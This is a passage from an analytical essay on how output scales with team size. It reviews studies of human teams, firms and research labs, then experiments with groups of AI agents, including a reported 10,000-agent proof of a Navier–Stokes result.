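The Coles' figures illustrate how little we can learn about more capable agents from differences between people. Suppose that citations measure contributions accurately and that contributions add up, so one leading physicist is worth about six others. To find out how many ordinary researchers would match an AI ten times as capable as one of them, we would also need to know how much more capable the leading physicist is. If the physicist is twice as capable, the formula n = k^(κ/λ) gives about 385 ordinary researchers. If the physicist is three times as capable, it gives about 43. The Coles' figures are consistent with both answers, because nobody has a unit for capability.

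The comparison also covers a narrow range of people. Even an average physicist has earned a doctorate and won a research job, so the gap between average and outstanding physicists, even if large, lies within a very selective group. We can infer little from it about how many untrained people it would take to replace a physicist, or how many physicists it would take to replace something much better at physics than Gell-Mann.

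These studies are also limited because they cover only discoveries that humans have made. They leave out problems that no human can solve, which are the ones where more researchers would help least. We can't learn from human history how many such problems exist or how valuable their solutions would be.

The studies of deaths have a similar gap. The 452 stars died over 28 years and belonged to an elite of nearly 13,000, about 5 percent of American academic life scientists, so when one died, thousands of others could take over. We would learn much more from seeing how the other 95 percent would do if all 13,000 disappeared at once. An AI far more capable than every other agent would have no such peers, so the ease with which science replaces one star at a time is not good evidence that ordinary agents could replace that AI.

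## Evidence from teams and organisations: how output grows with size

Whether ordinary agents can make up for a gap in capability depends largely on λ, the returns to parallel effort. In human teams, researchers can estimate λ by comparing groups of different sizes. The oldest such measurements come from Maximilien Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer who studied how well people push and pull loads. Comparing individuals with groups was only a secondary aim of his research. Psychologists cited his results for decades without being able to find the original article. Kravitz and Martin (1986), in *Ringelmann rediscovered*, describe it and date the data to the 1880s.

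| People pulling | Pull per person, relative to pulling alone | Total pull, in lone pullers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 93% | 1.86 |
| 3 | 85% | 2.55 |
| 4 | 77% | 3.08 |
| 5 | 70% | 3.50 |
| 6 | 63% | 3.78 |
| 7 | 56% | 3.92 |
| 8 | 49% | 3.92 |

The eighth person added nothing to the group's total pull. Ringelmann blamed the loss mainly on poor coordination, since people who pull at slightly different moments or angles waste some effort, but he knew that motivation might matter too.

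*The Ringelmann Effect* (Ingham, Levinger and colleagues, 1974) separated the two causes. In its first experiment, 102 male students pulled on a rope, alone and in groups of up to six. The average pull per person was 91 percent of the solo level in pairs, 82 percent in threes and 78 percent in sixes. Going from three people to six therefore raised the total pull by 90 percent, compared with 48 percent in Ringelmann's data.

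In the second experiment, 36 blindfolded students each pulled alone while believing that others were pulling behind them. The supposed teammates only swayed the rope and grunted occasionally, and no student became suspicious. Students pulled at 85 percent of their solo strength when they thought they were in a group of three, and at 86 percent when they thought they were in a group of six. Poor coordination can't explain these losses, because nobody else was pulling. If the two experiments are comparable, lost motivation accounts for 15 of the 18 percentage points lost in groups of three and 14 of the 22 lost in groups of six. Ingham and colleagues caution that small differences in procedure rule out a strict comparison.

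The students may have eased off because nobody could measure their individual contributions. They were also strangers with no practice as a team, so a trained crew might lose less. Copies of an AI model have no obvious reason to slack off, although researchers have looked for a similar effect among AI agents. Pulling a rope also requires almost no communication, so it is a poor guide to work such as programming.

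### Brooks's law

Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of a large operating system at IBM in the 1960s, concluded in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. One reason is that experienced members have to stop work to train the new ones.

Suppose ten programmers have four weeks of work left, or 40 programmer-weeks, and their manager adds five newcomers. Each newcomer needs three weeks of full-time teaching from one of the ten, so only five people work on the program during that time, and they complete 15 programmer-weeks. All fifteen then need another 1.7 weeks to finish the remaining 25, so the project takes 4.7 weeks instead of four. With 20 weeks of work left, the same five newcomers would have cut the total to about 15 weeks. Brooks's law is a warning about adding people late, and it doesn't imply that large teams are always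 slower. It matters less for AI agents, since new copies need no teaching.

Brooks's other reason applies at any stage. A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs who might need to communicate, or 45 pairs for ten people and 4,950 for 100. Suppose every pair has to keep in touch, and that this takes 1 percent of each person's working time per colleague. Ten people then do the work of 9.1, 50 do the work of 25.5, and 100 do the work of one, because each of them spends 99 percent of their time communicating.

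Few organisations work this way. If the 100 people form ten teams of ten, and only the team leaders talk to people outside their own team, the number of links falls from 4,950 to 495 and the group does the work of about 90 people. This works only if members of different teams rarely need to know what the others are doing. Programmers try to make that true by dividing a program into modules with fixed rules for exchanging data, so that someone can rewrite one module without consulting the people who wrote the others. When the work doesn't divide so neatly, team members have to pass questions to each other through their leaders, which reduces the saving.

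Brooks also recommended modelling programming teams on surgical teams, with a few highly skilled programmers writing most of the code and everyone else supporting them. The assistants help the skilled programmers get more done, and only a few people have to agree on the design, however many assistants there are.

### The dispute over open-source software

Open-source projects have public records of who changed what and when, so they should be a good place to measure λ. But two research groups at ETH Zurich studied such projects and reached opposite conclusions. Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much Is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, found that output grows faster than the number of developers. Ingo Scholtes and colleagues replied in 2016 that output grows much more slowly than the number of developers.

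| | Sornette and colleagues | Scholtes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 164 projects, most with fewer than 50 contributors | 58 popular projects, all with more than 50 |
| Output | commits (submitted sets of changes) in five days | characters changed in seven days |
| Team | everyone active in the same five days | everyone active in the previous 295 days |
| λ | about 1.33 | about 0.14 |
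| Output after doubling the team | 2.5 times as much | 1.1 times as much |

Sornette and colleagues offer two explanations for the high figure. Developers may prompt each other to do more, for example when one person's change gives others something to review or build on. Alternatively, a few people may do most of the work, and a larger group is more likely to include one of them. The second explanation, which involves no teamwork, would give the manager of a large volunteer project a reason to welcome everyone. It wouldn't apply to identical copies of an AI model, because none is much more productive than the others.

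Maillart and Sornette (2016), in *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, argued that both results could be right, because theirs holds for up to 30 to 50 people working at the same time and Scholtes and colleagues had studied only larger projects. They also objected to averaging output per person when a few people produce most of it.

The difference in samples explains little of the disagreement. In *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, Gut and Goldman (2024) reproduced both analyses and then applied each group's method to the other group's projects. With Sornette's method, they still found faster-than-proportional growth in 55 of Scholtes's 58 projects. With Scholtes's method, they found slower-than-proportional growth in 130 of the 159 Sornette projects they could locate.

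They traced part of the conflict to a flaw in each method. Sornette and colleagues estimated λ separately for each 250-day period and apparently kept only the statistically significant estimates, which discarded most of those near zero. Scholtes and colleagues included each project's first days online, when a few founders often upload code they wrote earlier, which makes small teams look extraordinarily productive. With both flaws corrected, Sornette's method finds faster-than-proportional growth in about 85 percent of all the projects and Scholtes's method in about 37 percent. The gap is half its original size but still large.

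Some of the remaining gap probably comes from how the two groups count team members. Under Scholtes's method, someone who makes one small change in January counts as a team member until October, so large teams include many people who do almost nothing. Counting only people active in the same five days may instead make large teams look too productive. In the rush before a release, more people contribute and each works harder, so output rises faster than headcount even if nobody benefits from having more colleagues.

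The best estimate comes from a later study by some members of Scholtes's group. In *Big Data = Big Insights?*, Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022) selected 201 projects to represent every team size from two to 1,711, merged the accounts of developers who used several names, and removed unusually large uploads. Output per person fell as teams grew on all eight measures they compared, which ranged from the number of commits to the complexity of the code. The estimates imply a λ between 0.66 and 0.80, so doubling the team raises output by roughly 60 to 75 percent.

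In a second analysis, Gote and colleagues compared teams whose members edited the code of the same number of colleagues, and did so equally often. Among these teams, doubling the size cut output per person by 22 to 30 percent, so λ is between about 0.5 and 0.65. The range from the first analysis is the better guide to what happens when a project grows, because people in bigger teams work with more colleagues, and people who work with more colleagues tend to produce more. But team size alone explained only about a tenth of the variation in output per person, so these averages predict little about any particular project.

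The same study suggests how research on small projects could produce the opposite result. In teams of up to about 50 people, each developer has more colleagues to work with as the team grows, which can hide the losses from size. On two of the eight measures, output per person seemed to peak at seven and at 19 members, but the peaks disappeared once the analysis accounted for how people worked together.

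Output per member appears to fall much less as a team grows when the work is modular. Among the larger projects that Scholtes and colleagues studied, it fell least in a catalogue of thousands of separate software libraries, each maintained by its own small team. Total output there rose by about 84 percent when the number of contributors doubled. Output per member fell most in a tightly integrated web framework, where total output dropped by nearly half when the team doubled. These two projects are the extremes of the sample, and the framework also had strict rules on testing and documentation, so its developers may have written less but better code.

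None of the measures used in this dispute shows how useful the code is. A one-line change that closes a security hole counts for less than a long block of comments. The results can also depend on the program that extracts the data. *Oops!...I did it again* (Hoess, Paradis and colleagues, 2025) repeated three earlier studies of software development with four such programs, and in one of the three the choice of program changed the conclusion. According to Gut and Goldman, an analysis of industrial projects mostly found no reliable sign that productivity rises or falls with scale.

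### What large and small research teams produce

Counts of output also leave out the possibility that large teams do a different kind of work. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans examined more than 65 million papers, patents and software products in a 2019 article in *Nature*, and concluded that large teams tend to develop existing ideas while small teams tend to disrupt them. They measured disruption by looking at what later authors cite:

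D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

Here i is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, j is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and k is the number that cite only the references. D approaches 1 if the paper makes its predecessors obsolete, because later authors cite it without them, and −1 if it builds on them, because later authors cite them together. A paper with i = 60, j = 20 and k = 20 has D = 0.4.

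As team size increased from one to 50 people, the typical paper fell 70 percentiles in disruption ranking, the typical patent 30 and the typical software product 50. The pattern also appeared when the same people worked in teams of different sizes, so it isn't only because unconventional scientists prefer small teams.

A paper with a low score can still be important. One of the paper's examples of development is the 1995 experiment in which a team at MIT produced a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter predicted 70 years earlier. Later papers cite the experiment alongside older work, yet it won the team's leader a share of a Nobel Prize. Some ideas need large teams because testing them takes expensive equipment and many specialists. It doesn't follow that a large team should split up, because its members might then be unable to do the experiment at all.

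Other researchers dispute the measure itself. Alexander Petersen and colleagues point out that a paper with a longer reference list gives later authors more chances to cite one of its references too, which lowers D even if the paper is just as original. In their reanalysis, the negative relationship with team size was very small and turned positive at about eight authors. Vincent Holst and colleagues found that a paper gets the highest possible score if a database has lost its reference list, because j and k are then both zero. They were criticising claims that science has become less disruptive over time, but missing references would also distort comparisons of team size if they were more common for small teams. The finding is therefore suggestive, but not firm enough to estimate how much originality a larger team loses.

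### Bigger laboratories and bigger grants

Research funders often choose between enlarging one laboratory and starting another. Isabelle Cook, Sam Grange and Adam Eyre-Walker studied this choice in 2015 with data on 398 heads of life-science research groups in the United Kingdom. Larger groups published more papers, but groups twice as large published less than twice as many. Group size was only very weakly related to how often the papers were cited and how prominent the journals were.

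They calculated that the same money produces more when spread across many small groups, unless a junior researcher costs less than a fifth as much as a group leader. This break-even point would follow if a leader adds as many papers as five junior researchers and each junior adds the same number. On that assumption, a leader with five juniors produces ten units of output. Doubling the group to 12 people raises output to 16, so λ is about 0.68 over that range.

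Returns are low in this example because the group has doubled its juniors but still has only one leader, as in Eeckhout and Kircher's model, where the manager's time is fixed. The extra juniors don't get in each other's way, and a funder who doubled the leaders too would double the output. An AI company could face the same limit if it has plenty of agents to run experiments but few people or systems able to choose good experiments.

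Jean-Michel Fortin and David Currie found a similar pattern for research funding in 2013. They compared the grants of Canadian university researchers in three disciplines with the papers and citations that followed. Impact generally rose less than proportionally with funding, and researchers whose grants increased did not reliably have more impact afterwards. Fortin and Currie recommended spreading the money over more researchers.

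If anything, such comparisons should overstate the benefits of large grants and groups, because funders try to give more to better researchers, and some of the extra output would then come from ability instead of money. But both studies count each laboratory's publications, so repeated or overlapping work in two small laboratories counts twice. Splitting one large group into ten could therefore increase the number of papers more than it increases knowledge.

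### What limits the size of firms

Firms grow beyond a few dozen people despite how much large groups lose. The economist Ronald Coase gave the standard explanation in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937). Buying everything on the market is costly too, since a buyer has to find suppliers, negotiate prices and write contracts. A firm avoids these costs by hiring people permanently and telling them what to do. It grows until organising one more task internally costs as much as paying an outsider to do it. Coase expected the internal cost to rise with size, because managers with more to oversee make more mistakes about where to use people and equipment.

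In 1967, Oliver Williamson turned this into a model of hierarchy in which instructions and reports lose some accuracy each time they pass from one level of management to the next. A larger firm needs more levels, so a smaller share of its workers' effort goes toward what the people at the top intend.

A simplified version shows how sensitive the best size is to these losses. Suppose each manager has ten subordinates, everyone earns the same wage, and a perfectly directed worker produces goods worth 1.5 times that wage. If a tenth of the value is lost at each level, a firm with 100 workers makes a profit but one with 1,000 makes a loss. If only a twentieth is lost, the most profitable size is 100,000 workers. AI managers that passed on information more accurately could therefore raise the limit on firm size.

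Even in the less efficient version, ten times as many workers produce nine times as much, so λ is about 0.95. The firm's thin profit margin stops it from growing long before extra workers stop adding to output. A government at war can keep adding people well past that point because it cares about total output and can accept a high cost per unit.

Real firms show little sign of a common best size. Robert Axtell found in 2001 that the number of American firms with at least a given number of employees is roughly inversely proportional to that number, so firms with at least 10,000 employees are about a tenth as common as those with at least 1,000. The retailer Walmart employs about two million people. Larger firms also tend to pay more than smaller ones for similar workers, which would be hard to afford if being large mainly wasted labour, although some can afford it because they face little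 competition.

Part of the explanation is that very large firms mostly avoid work in which everyone depends on everyone else. A shop assistant in Texas doesn't need to know what an assistant in Ohio is doing, and a second shop can sell the same goods as the first. Large firms also have advantages besides labour, such as cheaper supplies, well-known brands and expensive machinery that they can use around the clock. Their survival shows that these benefits can outweigh the losses from coordination, but we can't estimate λ from it. Looking only at surviving firms also leaves out those that grew too large and failed.

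The findings on small teams and large organisations could be reconciled if λ changes with size. *A theory of discrete hierarchies as optimal cost-adjusted productivity organisations* assumes that output can rise faster than headcount in small groups, because of specialisation and shared information, and then more slowly as they grow. An organisation would then do best if it were made up of small groups. That is consistent with the structure of most large organisations, but the evidence that output rises faster than headcount in small groups is the disputed result from open-source projects.

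### How AI changes the size of teams

AI could make teams larger or smaller. Scientists who use it tend to work in larger teams, but individual mathematicians working with AI now produce results that used to require collaborators. *AI and the Research Team* (Fourie, 2026) explains both with one model, in which a laboratory combines its leader's judgement with "execution", such as running experiments and writing code. Output is proportional to X^β, where X is the amount of execution and β is the elasticity of output with respect to X.

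When AI takes over some execution tasks, each unit of execution gets cheaper, so the leader takes on more work and needs more people for the tasks AI can't do. But each unit of execution needs fewer people. The first effect is stronger at the beginning, and the second is stronger once AI does nearly all the execution tasks. The figures below follow from Fourie's benchmark values, β = 0.6 and an AI cost one tenth of a person's, for a field in which AI can eventually do every execution task.

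| Share of execution tasks that AI does | Total execution | Human team members besides the leader |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| 75% | 17 | 4.2 |
| 93% | 88 | 6.5 |
| 99% | 255 | 2.5 |
| 100% | 316 | 0 |

Both columns are multiples of the level before AI. The team keeps growing until AI does about 93 percent of the work, then shrinks rapidly. These results depend strongly on β. If β were 0.3, extra execution would be worth less, so the team would grow by only about 25 percent and begin to shrink when AI did 74 percent of the work. The model also assumes that a laboratory can fund 88 times as much execution and find enough worthwhile projects for it, and that its leader's judgement can still guide all of it.

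Many fields would never reach the second stage. At the benchmark values, the team grows only up to a limit if more than about 7 percent of execution tasks always need a person. As a rough guide to this share, Fourie scored 30 fields by how much physical work their papers involve and found seven below the threshold. Theoretical computer science scored zero, as did algebra and number theory, while organic chemistry scored above 0.9.

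Fourie predicts that team size in a fully automatable field will most likely peak in early 2027 if scientists adopt AI as soon as it is capable enough, or in mid-2028 if adoption takes longer. These dates depend on several assumptions, including that progress on software tasks carries over to research. If adoption levels off between 80 and 100 percent of the tasks AI can do, the peak occurs in only half of the simulations.

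So far there is no sign of either stage. Fourie followed 2,279 heads of research groups through some 36,000 preprints and found no detectable link between AI progress and the number of authors per paper up to the end of 2025. The model predicts this for a period when few scientists used AI agents. Even in early 2026, only 20 percent of quantitative social scientists in one survey used coding agents regularly. Papers also usually appear long after a team forms, so changes in team size would show up late. Author counts will also miss part of the change because they leave out AI agents. In the model, a mathematician who ends up with no human colleagues directs more than 300 times as much work as the original team did.

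## Experiments with groups of AI agents

Researchers who study human teams can rarely change the number of people while keeping everything else the same. With AI agents, researchers can give the same problem to one copy of a model, then to three copies, then to thirty, and no copy gets tired or remembers the earlier rounds. These experiments should give cleaner evidence about the returns to parallel effort than studies of human teams do. But most have used no more than a few dozen agents, and models much weaker than the best ones of late 2026.

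### How to connect the agents

An AI agent in these experiments is a language model running in a loop. The model reads the task, chooses an action such as a web search, reads the result and chooses again. A multi-agent system runs several of these loops, and its designer decides which agents exchange messages. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares four arrangements.

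In an independent system, each agent works on the whole task alone, and a final step combines their answers. No agent sees another's work, so none can correct another's mistakes.

In a centralised system, an agent called the orchestrator splits up the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. The other agents communicate only with the orchestrator, which can catch their errors but can also delay them all.

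In a decentralised system, which has no leader, all the agents read each other's answers and discuss them for several rounds until they reach a consensus.

A hybrid system has an orchestrator but also lets the other agents send some messages directly to each other. It has two ways of catching mistakes, but its discussions take the longest.

### One agent or several on the same budget

Kim and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, alone and in each arrangement, on six sets of tasks. Anthropic withdrew one model before the last two sets, which left 260 combinations instead of 270. They kept the prompts, tools and computing budget the same throughout, so a group of agents, usually three, had to share the budget that a lone agent had to itself. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final version in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*.

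The last two columns below give the change relative to a single agent, so a rise from 35 to 63 percent counts as a gain of 81 percent.

| Task | Success rate of one agent | Best arrangement | Worst arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial research | 35% | +81% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 32% | +9% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
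| Fixing software bugs | 52% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% (independent) |
| Crafting items in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |

In the remaining set, jobs on a computer's command line, independent agents gained 2 percent and centralised groups lost 19 percent. Over all tasks and arrangements, the average change from using a group was −0.3 percent.

Financial research splits up well. One agent could read regulatory news, another could read a company's official filings, and a third could study its operations, while the orchestrator combined their findings. A lone agent had to do these things in turn and covered each thinly. In Minecraft, a lone agent could craft a stone wall in three steps: look up the recipe, move the stone into place and craft the wall. A centralised group assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the supplies, though the recipe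 took one step to find and every agent could already see the supplies. The group spent much of its budget on messages about unnecessary work.

These results don't measure λ, because Kim and colleagues divided a fixed amount of computing among more agents instead of giving each extra agent its own. Their comparison is useful to someone who has a fixed amount of computing and no deadline. A company that rents more chips to run more agents could do much better than the table suggests.

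It is also unclear how equal the budgets were. Kim and colleagues report that lone agents and hybrid groups had almost the same overall success rate, but that lone agents had five times as many successes per 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words). If both figures are right, the hybrid groups used nearly five times as many tokens, and equal budgets would have made the groups look worse.

### When extra agents stop helping

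The most practical finding is that adding agents is unlikely to help once a lone agent completes about 45 percent of the tasks in a set, because the group has less room to improve but still has to spend effort on coordination. Kim and colleagues derived this threshold from a statistical model in which the benefit of extra agents falls to zero as the lone agent's success rate rises to about 45 percent. The threshold correctly predicted whether groups would help in 15 of 16 combinations of AI model and task set for the software bugs and command-line jobs.

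The exact threshold deserves less confidence than this record suggests. Decentralised groups gained a little on office tasks, where lone agents already succeeded 63 percent of the time. The data also cover only six sets of tasks. When Kim and colleagues accounted for related results within each set, the link between the lone agent's success rate and the effect of group size was no longer statistically significant. The tasks on which groups lost most also had to be done in strict order, which may explain part of the apparent effect of capability. In the published version, Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical selection rule, not a universal principle.

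If something like it holds, better models will make groups less useful on any given task, and groups will be needed for harder tasks instead. A test of three newer models fits this. On web research, GPT-5.2 succeeded 45 percent of the time alone and 48 percent in its best group. Gemini 3.0 Pro rose from 36 percent alone to 50 percent in its best group, and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34 to 48 percent. Only a few Gemini agents were therefore needed to match a GPT-5.2 agent that was a quarter to a third better than each of them. But the gap between the single agents was small to begin with, and GPT-5.2 gained little from working in a group.

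Kim and colleagues also estimated how much extra work arose when agents' mistakes spread. Relative to a lone agent, it was 17.2 times as much in independent systems, 7.8 in decentralised ones, 5.1 in hybrid ones and 4.4 in centralised ones. These figures come from an analysis of the text that the agents produced while working, and are not multiples of the number of wrong answers. The groups failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as lone agents did. Independent systems did worst partly because Kim and colleagues designed their final step to place the answers side by side without a vote or any attempt to pick the best, so a good answer could easily go unused.

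On web research, groups that mixed strong and weak models did better with a weak orchestrator and strong workers than with a strong orchestrator and weak workers. With GPT-5 and the much smaller GPT-5 nano, the success rates were 21 and 19 percent, a small difference on 100 questions, but the direction was the same in all three companies' model families. This counts against the hope that a strong orchestrator could make up for weak workers. Both kinds of mixed group usually did worse than groups made up entirely of the stronger model.

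Some of the losses come from poor teamwork. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the computer scientist Diyi Yang reports that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share the work. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight language models in a setting where they were instructed to help their teammates and lost nothing by doing so. More capable models were not reliably more cooperative. Coordination losses may therefore persist as models improve, unless developers train them to work together.

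### How many agents a group is worth

A group of thirty agents that all give the same answer has produced only one answer. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, turn this idea into a formula, named after the engineer whose data showed people pulling less hard in larger groups. It gives the number of independent agents, N_eff, that would produce the same variety of answers as a group of N:

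N_eff = N / (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β))

The formula comes from survey statistics. If any two of N answers have a correlation of ρ, the N answers together carry as much information as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna assume that ρ = cN^(−β), where c sets how similar the answers are and β sets how quickly the similarity falls as the group grows.

To estimate c and β, a researcher has groups of two, three and five agents answer a few hundred questions and measures the variety of answers to each question as 2^H, where H is the entropy of the answers in bits. If five agents all agree, this equals 1, and if they give five different answers, it equals 5. If three answer 12 and two answer 15, H is 0.97 and the group counts as 1.96 agents. The researcher averages the results for each group size, then finds the c and β that bring the formula closest to those averages.

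When β = 0, the effective number of agents cannot exceed 1/c, however large the group. When β is between 0 and 1, the effective number eventually grows in proportion to N^β, so β is the elasticity of effective agents with respect to actual ones. When β is 1 or more, the effective number grows in proportion to N.

For copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, debating hard arithmetic word problems, the estimates are c = 0.57 and β = 0.014. With 30 copies, 30^(−0.014) is about 0.95, so the denominator is 1 + 0.57 × 29 × 0.95, or about 16.8, and 30/16.8 gives 1.79 effective agents. With a thousand copies, the formula gives only 1.93.

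Bertalanič and Fortuna compared these debates with groups whose members never saw each other's work but reread their own answers before the final vote.

| Arrangement | c | β | Effective agents in a group of 30 | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | – | – | 1 | 10% |
| Debate | 0.57 | 0.01 | 1.8 | 26% |
| Rereading their own answers | 0.34 | 0.25 | 6.1 | 28% |

Rereading left the group with more than three times as many effective agents, but the group solved hardly any more problems. Much of the extra variety consisted of different wrong answers. When a model does well, the measure can instead understate what the group contributes, because agents who all find the right answer count as one. On a hard multiple-choice exam, a later Qwen model scored 87 percent alone, and a debating group of five counted as 1.02 effective agents. That low number doesn't indicate poor teamwork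 when most of the agents agree because they are right. The effective number is therefore a poor guide to how much a group can achieve, though it identifies groups whose members have stopped adding anything new.

In another version of the experiment, agents read irrelevant answers to other problems instead of other agents' answers to the same problem. These groups had almost the same c and β as the groups that reread their own work. Bertalanič and Fortuna conclude that the gains people credit to debate come from taking a second look. Debate also used about 13 times as many input tokens as rereading, because every agent read 29 others' answers.

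Mixing three families of models also made the answers in a debate more varied. On the word problems, it raised the ceiling from about 1.8 to 2.9 effective agents, a smaller gain than groups got from rereading instead of debating. On the multiple-choice exam, where rereading made almost no difference, mixing raised the ceiling from 1.2 to 1.9. Copies of one model made very similar choices even before they talked to each other, which supports Trammell's worry about a hundred Einsteins. On the word problems, a larger Qwen model had a ceiling of 1.3 effective agents, lower than the small one's.

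Small trials predicted the results for larger groups well. Parameters estimated from groups of up to five agents predicted the effective number for groups of 7 to 30 with an average error of 5.5 percent for the small Qwen model, and 12 percent or less for two other model families. An ordinary power law, which assumes a constant λ, was off by 32 percent for the Qwen model. But all the agents answered the same question, so the formula doesn't cover groups that divide a large job among their members.

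### The best size for a group

Other researchers have looked for the best group size. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, had one to eight copies of a model discuss exam questions. Their instructions gave the copies different personalities and areas of expertise. They spoke in turn for three rounds, each reading the whole conversation so far, and then the first copy gave the group's answer.

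Groups of small models got worse with every added agent. Groups of models about ten times as large usually improved at first and then declined, and the best number of agents depended on the subject. Qwen2.5-72B answered 61 percent of algebra questions correctly with two agents, 73 percent with four and 65 percent with eight. On college physics, it did equally well with three to six agents.

These percentages come from few answers. Li and colleagues used 17 questions per subject and asked each three times, so the algebra scores correspond to 31, 37 and 33 correct answers out of 51. The rise and decline is more believable than any particular best group size, because it also appeared in a different discussion system and when the researchers held text length constant. On difficult competition mathematics, a single copy reasoning step by step clearly beat the groups, which broke up the argument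 and let errors build up.

The amount of reading in these conversations grows with roughly the square of the group's size. Suppose each agent speaks three times and, before each turn, reads everything said so far. Four agents then produce 12 messages and read 66 in total, while eight produce 24 and read 276. Doubling the group roughly quadruples the reading, as it does the number of pairs in Brooks's argument about programmers. Li and colleagues mention a design that avoids this growth by having agents pass messages only along the links of a network. With this design, groups could include hundreds or thousands of agents, and their performance rose along an S-shaped curve before levelling off.

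Brooks's remedy was a surgical team, in which specialists support one chief programmer. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tested a version of it on AI agents. They first had between one and 32 agents build eight web applications without this structure. Token use per agent was lowest at about eight agents. Eight is not necessarily the best number for getting work done, because an agent that did nothing would also lower the average. Total token use kept rising as agents were added, and Wu and colleagues did not report how this affected the quality of the applications.

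Wu and colleagues then built a surgical team, with a coordinator and several specialists, and gave it five applications to program. It completed 84 percent of the required functions, compared with 51 percent for MetaGPT, an older system that also gives agents different roles, but it used four times as many tokens and took nearly six times as long. In a comparison with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the team completed 86 percent of the functions and Claude Code 82 percent. The team used about the same number of tokens and took a third longer, so a well-organised team was roughly as good as one good agent. The researchers didn't vary the size of the team, so it is still unknown whether its structure lets larger groups work efficiently.

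### Many tries at the same problem

Best-of-n, also called repeated sampling when one model makes all the attempts, needs no organisation. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues had models attempt the same problem up to thousands of times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. On a set of real software bugs, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek solved 15.9 percent with one attempt and 56 percent with 250, more than the 43 percent that the best system at the time solved with a single attempt.

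Over that range, λ was only about 0.23. If every bug had been equally hard, ten attempts would already have solved 82 percent of them. But the model almost always solved some bugs and almost never solved others, so most extra attempts went to bugs it had already solved or had almost no chance of solving.

The software bugs came with tests that could identify a working repair. Without a reliable checker, Brown and colleagues found that voting and automatic scoring stopped improving after a few hundred attempts, even though correct answers kept appearing. Suppose 5 percent of a model's answers are right and 20 percent repeat the same mistake. After 100 attempts, the chance of at least one right answer is over 99 percent, but a vote will almost certainly choose the mistake, and more attempts make that even more likely.

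Voting works better when the wrong answers differ from one another. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiment, the right answer to a word problem could win with far fewer than half the votes, because agents who made mistakes gave many different numbers. On the multiple-choice exam, each question had only three wrong options and copies tended to choose the same one, so 30 separate answers were worth about as much as those of 1.07 agents.

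Repeated sampling is still the baseline for more elaborate groups of agents. To justify the added communication, a group has to do better than the same number of separate tries. In the very large runs of 2026, many agents try different approaches at once and share what they find.

### Ten thousand agents and one proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Millennium Prize Problems asked whether their solutions always stay smooth or whether speeds can become infinite. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 agents proved that a fluid initially at rest can reach infinite speed in a finite time under a smooth outside force. They finished about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. One agent working at the same speed would have needed about 100 years to do as much work.

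The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages, an average of 270 per agent, or one every 20 minutes. Ten thousand agents form about 50 million pairs, so if each message went to one recipient, at least 94 percent of the pairs never communicated directly. Small experiments in which every agent reads everything are therefore a poor guide to this run. Under Li and colleagues' reading rules, 10,000 agents speaking once each would have had to read 50 million messages in total.

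People made several important decisions, although Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* calls the agents autonomous. OpenAI's staff gave some groups the versions of the problem that called for a proof of smoothness and others those that called for a counterexample. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, used the company's coding agent to collect the most useful insights from each group and passed these on to the others. This is close to Scherer's advice to work in rounds, and makes copies of one model less likely to all try the same thing.

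The run cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at the public price of its GPT-6 Astra model. The tokens used on Navier–Stokes would account for $6.5 million of that. The actual cost is unknown, because OpenAI used a more capable, unreleased model.

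Mathematics suits this kind of search unusually well. Only one of the 10,000 agents has to find the decisive step, and failed attempts waste only computing time. Agents can also build on a result that another agent has proved without repeating the work, and they don't have to wait for physical experiments. A computer can check every step of a finished proof written in the language Lean, so nobody has to trust the agents or read billions of tokens to look for a mistake. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and verify it.

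This kind of checker can't judge whether an unfinished approach is promising, and much of the search consisted of such judgements. People must also confirm that the formal statement in Lean expresses the problem they meant to solve. In most other fields, final answers are also harder to check. Ten thousand agents could each propose a business strategy in an afternoon, but no program could pick the best one.

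The run shows that a very large group can solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, but not that the group had to be so large. A single success is compatible with very different chances of success per agent. If each agent had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of finding the proof, the full group would have succeeded 63 percent of the time, and a group of 1,000 less than 10 percent of the time. If each agent's chance was instead 1 in 100, a hundred agents would have had the same 63 percent chance, and nearly all the others were unnecessary.

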